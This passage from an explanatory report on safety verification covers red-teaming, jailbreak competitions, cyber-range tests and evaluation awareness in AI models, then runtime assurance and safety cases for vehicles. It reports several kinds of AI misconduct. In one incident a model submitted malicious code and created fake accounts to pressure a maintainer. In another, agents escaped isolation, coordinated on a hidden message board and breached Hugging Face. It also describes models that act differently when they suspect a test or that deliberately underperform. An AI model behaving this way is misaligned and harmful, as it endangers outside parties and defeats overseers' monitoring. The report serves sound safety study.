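Most of the danger comes from the riskiest requests, so the method extrapolates from those. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that −log Q(n) often shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, if Q is 10⁻⁸ for one request in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for one in 1,000, the exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for one in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000. The method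 converts each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), which turns this pattern into a straight line against log n, and fits the line to the ten highest scores.

The main experiments covered requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. On average, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A minority of much larger errors raised that average, since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

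Predicting one exact sentence misses other wordings of the same instructions, so in a smaller experiment the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. The average error in the highest elicitation probability was 0.17. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under instructions for many different jobs. The average error was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 on the questions where developers most need a forecast, those where no instruction in the test sample had made the bad answer the more likely one.

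Jones and colleagues also forecast the total risk, which is the chance that at least one request produces the harmful answer. This risk can be high even when no single request is dangerous. When they started from 1,000 requests, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

Developers can use a forecast that is too low a third of the time as a warning, but not as an upper bound. The method relies on ten data points, which may not reveal the shape of the extreme tail, and it gives no margin of error for its forecasts. The researchers checked the forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test sample, whereas widely used models answer billions of requests. They also drew the test and deployment requests from the same distribution, but a determined attacker will depart from it and change each request in response to the last refusal.

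## Red-team evaluation as a search for a failure

In a red-team evaluation, people or programs imitate a determined attacker by searching for a condition in which the system fails. They use the result of each test to choose the next one.

One confirmed failure disproves the claim that a system is safe in every admissible condition, but a search that finds none does not prove the claim, because the system may still fail in a condition that nobody tried.

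### Searching for a crash

Control engineers call automated search of this kind *falsification*. A program scores each condition by how close the system comes to a violation, then moves towards conditions with worse scores. Suppose the vehicle from the stopping-distance example has 40 m of clear road, with friction again between 0.3 and 0.8 and delay between 0.1 and 0.5 seconds. The score is the margin, which is the clear distance minus the stopping distance:

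*margin = 40 − v·t − v²/(2·μ·g).*

A positive margin is the length of road left when the vehicle stops, and a negative margin means that it hits the obstacle. A simple search has four steps:

1. Pick a starting condition, such as friction 0.7 and delay 0.2 s, and compute its margin.
2. Compute the margins of the neighbouring conditions, changing either the friction by 0.1 or the delay by 0.1 s in each direction. Skip any condition outside the set C.
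3. Move to the neighbour with the lowest margin and return to step 2.
4. Stop when no neighbour has a lower margin or when the budget runs out.

| Move | Friction | Delay | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.7 | 0.2 s | +20.6 m |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 s | +17.9 m |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 s | +14.1 m |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 s | +8.3 m |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 s | −1.2 m |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 s | −2.7 m |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.4 s | −4.2 m |
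| 7 | 0.3 | 0.5 s | −5.7 m |

The fourth move reaches a crash, which is a counterexample, so the search could stop there. Three more moves lead to the worst corner of the rectangle. Reaching the first crash takes at most 17 calculations, one for the starting point and four for each move. Only about 5% of the rectangle is unsafe, so 17 random draws would miss every crash more than 40% of the time.

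The search is efficient because the margin shows which direction is more dangerous. A program that recorded only "crash" or "no crash" would get the same result from the first four conditions in the table, which would give it no basis for choosing where to search next.

With 50 m of clear road, the search would follow the same path and stop at a margin of 4.3 m. The vehicle is safe in that case, but the proof comes from the argument that lower friction and longer delay always lengthen the stopping distance, not from the search. Suppose a software fault disabled the brakes whenever friction was between 0.54 and 0.56. The search steps from 0.6 to 0.5, so it would miss the fault and report the same 4.3 m. Engineers can start from many points and vary the step size, but they may still miss a narrow enough fault.

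### From vehicles to language models

For a language model, a condition includes the user's request, the earlier conversation, the operator's instructions, the tools the model can use, and settings such as how long it may work. People or programs can vary all of these, and the programs often use a second language model to write new requests and adjust them after each answer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, uses a tool called Petri in which language models simulate the entire environment. As AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains, the tested model's actions reach no real system.

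A person or another model can grade how close each answer comes to a violation, since no formula gives the margin for a language model. Testers can also use the elicitation probability, which may rise from one request to the next even while every sampled answer is harmless. Because answers vary at random, testers must try each promising condition several times.

Red-teamers have to check a reported failure before treating it as a counterexample. The grader may have marked a harmless answer as harmful, or the test may have used conditions that the safety claim doesn't cover. For example, a failure with the safety filters off does not refute a claim about a product that always runs with them on.

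### How much a failed search is worth

A search that finds no failure is stronger evidence of safety the more likely it was to find a failure if one existed. Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a system has a serious flaw. Finding nothing lowers that chance to 9% if their search would detect such a flaw 90% of the time, but only to 47% if it would detect the flaw 10% of the time.

Searches differ in strength partly because their computing budgets differ. In 2026, AISI showed that raising an AI agent's computing limit changes its measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A model that fails a dangerous task under a tight limit may succeed under a looser one. Greater access also strengthens a search, because testers who can read a model's reasoning or switch off its filters can find problems that would take an outsider much longer to uncover.

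However long a red-team search lasts, its result applies only to the system that was attacked. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which Anthropic invited outsiders to defeat prototype filters on its model Claude. In an estimated 3,000 hours, 183 people found no single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype blocked too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a less restrictive version and put it online in February 2025 as a challenge with eight levels. Over about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours attacking it, and four passed every level.

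Skilled attackers also adapt to the defence they face. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 published defences for language models, most of which had originally been reported to allow almost no successful attacks. Attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original figures were therefore poor evidence of how well the defences would resist an attacker who had studied them.

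A low success rate per attempt can also be misleading. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a public competition to make 22 AI agents break their rules in 44 realistic scenarios. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. If each attempt independently had a 3% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. In follow-up tests, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

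OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which are designed to get around a model's safety training. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This is a large improvement, but the 8.5% of requests that Astra does not refuse still refute any claim that it always refuses. OpenAI also retests its models on jailbreaks from earlier rounds, which can show whether an old failure has returned but not whether a new one exists.

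Testers can measure the strength of a search directly by planting flaws and counting how many it finds. AISI used this approach in 2025 to evaluate ten methods for detecting models that deliberately underperform in tests. One team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones. If those methods found nothing suspicious in a new model, that would add little confidence that the model was showing its full abilities.

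Known failures, like planted ones, can be used to test whether a search works. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents and no others of similar severity.

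Finding four out of four incidents is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Testing a search on planted or known flaws also measures only how well it detects similar flaws, and some hidden triggers cannot be found by any practical test.

### A simulated company network

When testers look for dangerous abilities, the "failure" they seek is the model's success at a harmful task. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes such a test on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. AISI's earlier ranges had a planted weakness for models to find, but Zero Energy, its hardest range to date, had no planted weakness.

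Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The results were:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
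| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The headline figure of five hours comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault.

These successes refute the claim that the two models cannot break into a hardened network without human help. What else follows depends on the test conditions, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out in detail:

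| Condition | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Whether a member of the public could get the same help from the model |
| Automated defences, but no security team responding to the attack | Whether the model could avoid detection or keep its access |
| A setup error gave extra access to internal systems, though no passwords | Whether the model could get in from outside |
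| No internet access | Whether online resources would make the attack faster |
| A small network with no cloud systems or real users | Whether the model would do as well on a larger network, with more ways in but more to search |

Switching off the safeguards makes sense when the aim is to find the limits of a model's ability, because a model that fails without them will probably fail with them too. But safeguards may stop a model from doing something it can otherwise do, so the result is not an estimate of the risk from the public product.

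GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which implies, with 95% confidence, that it would succeed on this network at least 78% of the time. The runs give no such lower bound for other networks, because all 12 used the same one.

When a model fails such a test, the result can soon stop being good evidence of what the model cannot do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier outside evaluation, found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI then saw the same model succeed in every completed run on Zero Energy. Both results may be correct, because the targets differed and the setup error gave the model a head start. But anyone who had read the earlier result as a limit on the model's ability would have been too confident. According to Thesis9, AISI notes that even GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts.

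The next version of the range will have separate tests for an attacker who starts outside the network and one who already has a foothold. The difference between the two success rates would show how much the extra access helped.

### Replaying an incident under changed conditions

In July 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on a task that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access and ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

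AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI chose permissive conditions to measure what a model could do for an attacker. Other conditions were unintended. Cyber Daily reports that a configuration error had left the tasks without an apparent solution, and AISI said this pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches. AISI also said it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions not to deceive people.

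Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", so it might have attacked only because it had concluded that they were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident with different information. During long tasks, models periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers edited Mythos 5's summary from just before the attack and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's actions.

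The edits added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet connection was real. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16, it still continued the attack in every observed run. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 runs out of 25. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The researchers note that such an instruction would normally appear in the user's or operator's prompt, not in the model's own summary.

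A test that only asked Mythos 5 about the attack would therefore have given a misleading result. Six of the seven models in the replays often continued the attack in conditions where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. That number depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

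To see whether the incident was isolated, Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party, and the main explanation in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not proceeding |
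|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked impractical, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because an attack would be harmful or out of scope, which is better evidence of restraint if its written reasoning reflects what drove its behaviour. None of the percentages estimate how often the models would attack in ordinary use, because every scenario was a cybersecurity challenge that had already gone badly.

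### Models that suspect a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, good test results may not carry over to deployment. In the 100 challenges, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as intended, in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's later models raised it far more often and attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of this improvement came from better alignment rather than better recognition of tests.

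If a model often suspects that it is being tested, testers could miss most of its misbehaviour. Suppose a model suspects in 95% of test runs that it may be in an alignment evaluation and never misbehaves in those runs, but misbehaves in 10% of the others. Testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.5% of runs, even if the model suspects nothing in deployment and misbehaves 10% of the time there.

Running more tests of the same kind would reduce the uncertainty only slowly. After 300 clean runs, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1%. But the model would suspect a test in all but about 15 of those runs, and 15 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18% when it does not suspect one. This calculation is pessimistic because a model may suspect a test without changing its behavior.

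In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that the size of that change matters more than the frequency of suspicion. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and scored 43% of transcripts as showing that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

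A model that suspects its targets are simulated can also look worse than it is, because it may attack them when it would leave real ones alone. In the 100 challenges, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs and the other models in less than 10%. This makes GPT-6 Astra's attack rate of 32% hard to interpret, although its attacks broke the rules of the task even if the targets were simulated.

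### Attempts to make tests more representative

One remedy is to remove clues that reveal a test. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, after trying to conceal where the agent was. The agent still named AISI and identified one of its human operators.

Another approach is to build tests from real events, as Järviniemi and colleagues did. In their 100 challenges, every model except GPT-6 Astra described the online services as real more often than as simulated. GPT-6 Astra suspected a simulation so often that the researchers left it out of the incident replays. They are now trying to make their simulations more realistic.

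Realism can also conflict with safety. After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes real-time monitoring of tests and tighter controls on internet access. These controls protect outsiders, but an agent tested without internet access works under different conditions from an agent that a real attacker has connected to the internet.

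Testers can also try to measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the challenges were for, it said in 45% of its answers that they tested alignment, although it had raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The question may have prompted the idea, so neither figure shows how often the model recognised the test while working.

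Some researchers have instead tried to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to write code in one style during tests and another in deployment. They then altered the model's internal activity to weaken its recognition of tests, and it wrote code in its deployment style even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. The researchers could confirm that the method worked because they had planted the difference in style. Testers do not know in advance how an ordinary model behaves in deployment, so they cannot check in this way whether suppressing recognition has revealed that behaviour.

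## When real conditions fall outside the assumed set

A vehicle that provably stops within 50 m on any road with a friction coefficient of at least 0.3 may still hit an obstacle on ice. Engineers can add ice to the set C, keep the vehicle off icy roads, or have it detect ice and slow down. They also have to allow for conditions that nobody thought of and for mistakes in the proof.

### Drawing the set

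Engineers usually limit an automated vehicle's operating conditions by specifying an *operational design domain* (ODD). FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025) defines this as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system is specifically designed to function. These can include weather, time of day, area, and the type of road and traffic. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) sets out a common structure for describing them.

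The operational design domain (ODD) restricts where people may use the vehicle, whereas the proof covers the assumed set of conditions, C. The proof applies throughout the ODD only if C contains every condition that can arise there. This is hard to check when engineers describe the two in different terms. Suppose the ODD excludes snow and air temperatures below freezing, while the proof assumes a friction coefficient of at least 0.3. A bridge can be icy when the air is at 2 °C, so a vehicle crossing it may have less friction than the proof assumes and be outside C while still inside its ODD.

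The range of possible camera images is even harder to define. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, point out that engineers mostly use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the range of inputs. Limits on weather or position also do not translate directly into limits on images.

One way to set the limits is to work back from hazards. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) traces each hazard to its possible causes, turns conditions such as rain and fog into limits, and adjusts the limits using operating data. *When and How Severely* (2026) examines how much sensor noise a driving model tolerates in six scenarios, and finds that a single limit for all six is too strict in four. Separate limits would let the vehicle operate more often,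 but it would have to recognise which scenario it was in.

### Known and unknown hazards

A vehicle can be dangerous even when nothing in it has broken. For example, an emergency braking system may mistake a road sign for a vehicle and brake hard on a motorway. The standard ISO 21448 deals with hazards of this kind. In the standard's forerunner, ISO (2019) sorted driving scenarios into four groups, with a different aim for each:

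| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Keep or enlarge this group | Improve the system or restrict its use |
| Unknown | No action | Search for these scenarios so that they become known |

Restricting the system's use shrinks the ODD, so a known hazard can disappear from the list without any change to the vehicle.

The current standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), keeps the four groups. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that manufacturers must show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets criteria they set in advance. They must also monitor vehicles on the road, partly to check whether their estimate of that risk was right. These requirements are much weaker than a worst-case guarantee because they accept that some hazardous scenarios will remain undiscovered.

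Engineers can use how often testing still reveals new hazards to estimate how much they have missed. Suppose 10,000 hours of driving reveal many kinds of hazard, 30 of which occur in only one hour each. Using a method devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, engineers would estimate the chance that the next hour will reveal a new kind at about 30 in 10,000, or 0.3%. The estimate doesn't measure how serious the new hazard would be and, like other estimates from random tests, it depends on future driving resembling past driving.

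### Whether the list is complete

Some lists of conditions are complete by construction, such as one that divides roads into those with friction of at least 0.3 and those with friction below 0.3. But this kind of reasoning cannot establish that friction, delay and clear distance are the only quantities that matter. Shakeri, in *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs*, warns against defining a vehicle's operational domain by adding up observed conditions, because the result contains only known conditions.

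Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, treats completeness as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Reviewers can ask which method the engineers used to look for hazards, how diligently they applied it and how well it has worked in the past. Their answer will be a judgement, but the doubt about completeness will be explicit.

Engineers can also make the vehicle treat any condition that it does not recognise as outside the ODD. They then need a runtime monitor that can tell when something is unfamiliar. Dario and colleagues, who study a neural network that finds the runway in images taken during landing, distinguish three types of monitor:

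| Monitor | What it checks | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Whether conditions are within the stated limits | Fog is thicker than the limit allows |
| Out of distribution | Whether the input resembles the training data | The runway has markings that no training image contained |
| Out of model scope | Whether the network is likely to be wrong | The image looks ordinary, but the network misplaces the runway |

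An unfamiliar image is only a rough sign that a network will make an error. Dario and colleagues note that it may handle some unfamiliar images well and fail on some familiar ones.

### Switching to a simpler controller

Detecting a problem helps only if the system can then do something safe. In *runtime assurance*, a monitor hands control to a simple, verified controller when it is no longer safe to rely on the main one. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) traces to Seto, Sha and colleagues. The main controller may be a neural network too complicated to verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the fallback controller does not have to do everything the main one does, as long as it can keep the system safe or return it to safety. In a version based on reachable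 states, each step works like this:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor computes every state that the system could reach before the next check if it carried out the command, including under the worst admissible disturbance.
3. If the fallback controller could keep the system safe from all of those states, the command goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over at once.

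If the system starts in a state from which the fallback controller can keep it safe, then by induction it will always be in such a state, whatever the main controller proposes. This guarantee holds only while the disturbances stay within the assumed limits.

The monitor has to switch well before the property fails. The two-wheeled robot described earlier is allowed to tilt up to 10 degrees, but its motor can withstand the worst gusts indefinitely only if the tilt is 3 degrees or less. If the monitor waited until the tilt reached 9 degrees, no controller could stop the robot from going past 10. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends this kind of check from the next few moments to the whole journey, for example by checking whether a command would leave the vehicle enough budget to reach its remaining checkpoints.

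### The vehicle meets ice

Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s with 50 m of clear road. The friction coefficient is 0.3, but it drops to 0.1 where the road ahead turns to ice. On the ice, the vehicle can stop within 50 m only from 9.4 m/s or less, so the fallback controller has to slow it to that speed.

If the monitor detects the ice only when the wheels start to slip, the switch comes too late. Slowing to 9.4 m/s on the ice takes about 77 m, including a reaction delay of half a second. If an obstacle appeared 50 m ahead just as the wheels began to slip, the vehicle would hit it at 11.9 m/s (43 km/h), even with the brakes fully on.

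The monitor therefore has to recognise ice from a distance. In the worst case, an obstacle appears on the ice, 50 m ahead, just as the monitor recognises that the ice begins s metres away. The vehicle travels 7.5 m before the brakes act. It then brakes with friction 0.3 until it reaches the ice and 0.1 after that. It stops in time if

*15² ≤ 2·g·(0.3·(s − 7.5) + 0.1·(50 − s)),*

which means that s must be at least 44 m. Each extra second that the monitor takes to identify the ice adds 15 m to the distance at which it must first see it.

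If the sensors can recognise ice only from 30 m, the vehicle must slow down wherever ice is possible, before it detects any. For example, it could slow down whenever the air temperature is below 4 °C. This would cover most icy roads, but it would also slow the vehicle on many dry winter roads.

### Missed detections and false alarms

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) breaks down the claim that a vehicle responds safely when it leaves its ODD. The vehicle must measure the conditions correctly, recognise that they are outside the limits, and carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre", such as pulling over. If each step fails in at most 2% of cases, the response fails in at most 6%. Once the vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer can track the share of heavy snowfalls that the sensors miss and the share of manoeuvres that succeed. If the sensors miss a larger share than was assumed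 in the safety argument, engineers have to reconsider the argument.

False alarms matter too. Suppose a vehicle meets ice on one trip in 1,000, and its monitor misses 5% of icy trips and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. In 100,000 trips, the monitor will detect ice on 95, miss it on 5, and raise 999 false alarms. More than 90% of its alarms will be false, and the owner may be tempted to switch the monitor off.

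Detection rates measured in one setting may not carry over to another. For example, Peper and colleagues' validation score detected every severe change they tried, but they did not test it on moderate ones. Some studies do not test whether a system can detect leaving its ODD. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) tested a monitor for missed objects but assumed that a separate monitor would detect when the vehicle left its ODD. Its results therefore do not show how reliably a vehicle would detect conditions outside its ODD, such as ice.

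Engineers can include a monitor's errors in the safety calculation. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* describes work by Kaczmarek that bounds the risk of failure over a limited period, using the monitor's delay and its measured rates of misses and false alarms. This method works for random errors with known rates, but an attacker who can make an icy road look dry to the sensors can cause a miss every time, however rarely the monitor misses ice in tests.

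### Doubt about the safety argument

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that the rules are built around a *safety case*, an assurance case in which the manufacturer argues that its vehicle is safe. Regulators then have to decide how far to trust that argument.

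A very low claimed failure rate is worth little if there is a substantial chance that the claim is wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a 10⁻⁷ chance of an accident per flight, but that the other 10% are much worse, at 10⁻². A passenger who boards a new model without knowing which kind it is accepts a risk of up to

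*0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³,*

or one in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the certified figure. Nearly all of this comes from the chance that the claim is wrong, so making the claim stronger barely helps:

| Change to the example | Risk to plan for |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| Claimed rate of 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99% confidence in the claim instead of 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Backup claim of 10⁻⁴ if the main claim is wrong | 1 in 100,000 |

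The backup claim in the last row is a separate argument that the risk would be at most 10⁻⁴ even if the main argument failed. A fallback controller can support such a claim if it does not depend on the main argument's assumptions. If both depend on the same friction sensor, one fault could defeat both. Without a backup claim, the only certain upper limit on the failure rate is 1, and the risk to plan for rises to 10%.

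Safe operation gradually reduces the doubt. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a claimed accident rate of 10⁻⁵ per mission, held with 80% confidence. They calculate that justifying a bound of 10⁻⁴ takes 1,000 accident-free missions. This is a reason to introduce a new system in small numbers and watch it closely.

### Adding up confidence

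A safety case depends on many claims, and small doubts about each can add up. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examined part of an argument that an advanced AI model was unable to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. That part had seven components, and reaching 95% confidence in the overall claim required about 99.3% confidence in each.

Barrett and colleagues combined the confidences in two ways, which give nearly the same answer here. Multiplying the seven confidences gives 0.993⁷, or about 0.95. Adding the seven doubts of 0.7% gives a total doubt of 4.9%. If reviewers were only 95% confident in each component, overall confidence would fall to 70% by multiplication or 65% by addition. They think 99.3% would be very hard to reach for judgements about future events, and expect a complete safety case to be harder still. They caution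 that the result assumes every component must be true, and that several different arguments for the same claim might do better.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either method for general use, although both come from their earlier work. The methods always produce low confidence in the top claim and almost entirely ignore how the argument fits together. Suppose testing and code analysis each have a 10% chance of missing the same fault. The chance that both miss it is at most 10%, but adding the doubts gives 20%, which wrongly implies that the second check increased the risk. The newer method distinguishes such overlapping checks from claims that must all be true.

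### Looking for reasons to change one's mind

Rushby's indefeasibility criterion handles doubt qualitatively. A safety case meets it if nobody can imagine a new defeater that would make them stop believing the case. In an example Rushby borrows from Bertrand Russell, Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and concludes that it is two. She is right, but only by luck, because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. "The clock may have stopped" is a defeater that she should have ruled out.

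For the vehicle, "the road may be icy" is a defeater. Engineers can answer it by showing that the monitor recognises ice from at least 44 m, or by restricting the claim to places where ice cannot form. Rushby accepts that some evidence, such as testing, will always be incomplete, and lets reviewers decide how much is enough. But engineers must eliminate any flaw that makes evidence worthless, such as testing a different version of the software.

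One objection is that nobody can know they have thought of every defeater. Rushby replies that the demand is valuable because it is so strict, and that engineers can turn the doubt into a claim about how thoroughly they searched. This is a good way to organise a review, but it does not show how often thorough searches miss something important. Bishop and colleagues suggest collecting data on how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much, which would account for defeaters that nobody imagined.

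Relying on numbers can also lead people to overlook a specific warning. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the *Challenger* disaster, engineers doubted that the space shuttle's rubber seals would work in the cold, while managers relied on low numerical estimates of risk. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore keep indefeasibility as the main test and use numbers as a supplement. An estimate of overall confidence would not have addressed the engineers' objection about conditions on the day of the launch.

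### An isolation assumption that failed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". The agents had no direct internet access and were supposed to work separately, but they could install software packages through an internal service. That service was connected to the internet, and the agents used it to reach outside systems and to leave messages for one another. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

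The safety of the test depended on the agents being unable to reach the internet or communicate with each other, but they could do both. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. An analysis that treated each run as independent would have badly underestimated what the agents could do, because each could build on what the others had found.

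The failure was visible well before anyone stopped it, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026):

| Date | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw messages and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn of the message board |
| 4–5 July | Agent activity put the package service out of action | Security staff closed a known route and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed |
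| By 16 July | Hugging Face's automated detection flagged an intrusion | Hugging Face contained it and announced it publicly |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked them to the intrusion the next day |

The repair in early July removed one way the isolation assumption could fail, but nobody reconsidered the assumption. By 8 July, the agents had internet access and a message board again. In ISO 21448 terms, the staff had addressed one known hazardous scenario but not the unknown ones.

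OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have left time to stop the runs, a simple fallback that has little downside in a test. The estimate is probably optimistic for new kinds of incident, because OpenAI had improved the monitoring for its investigation using what it learned from this one.

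OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It is also building more strongly isolated sandboxes and has set clearer rules on who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That may be too long, since one agent in the incident gave another a deadline of six minutes. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to shut down runs automatically.

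Stronger sandboxes would not prevent every such failure. OpenAI reports that a configuration mistake at Irregular, an outside company that tests OpenAI's models, gave models internet access during tests that were meant to be isolated. No agent had to break out, because the isolation was missing from the start. A monitor that checked for outside connections could detect both breakouts and missing isolation, if it did not rely on the same configuration.

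## What cannot be verified, and at what cost

If engineers avoided wrong assumptions about the environment by making none, the set C would contain every conceivable environment, and very few useful safety properties would hold in all of them.

### When every environment is admissible

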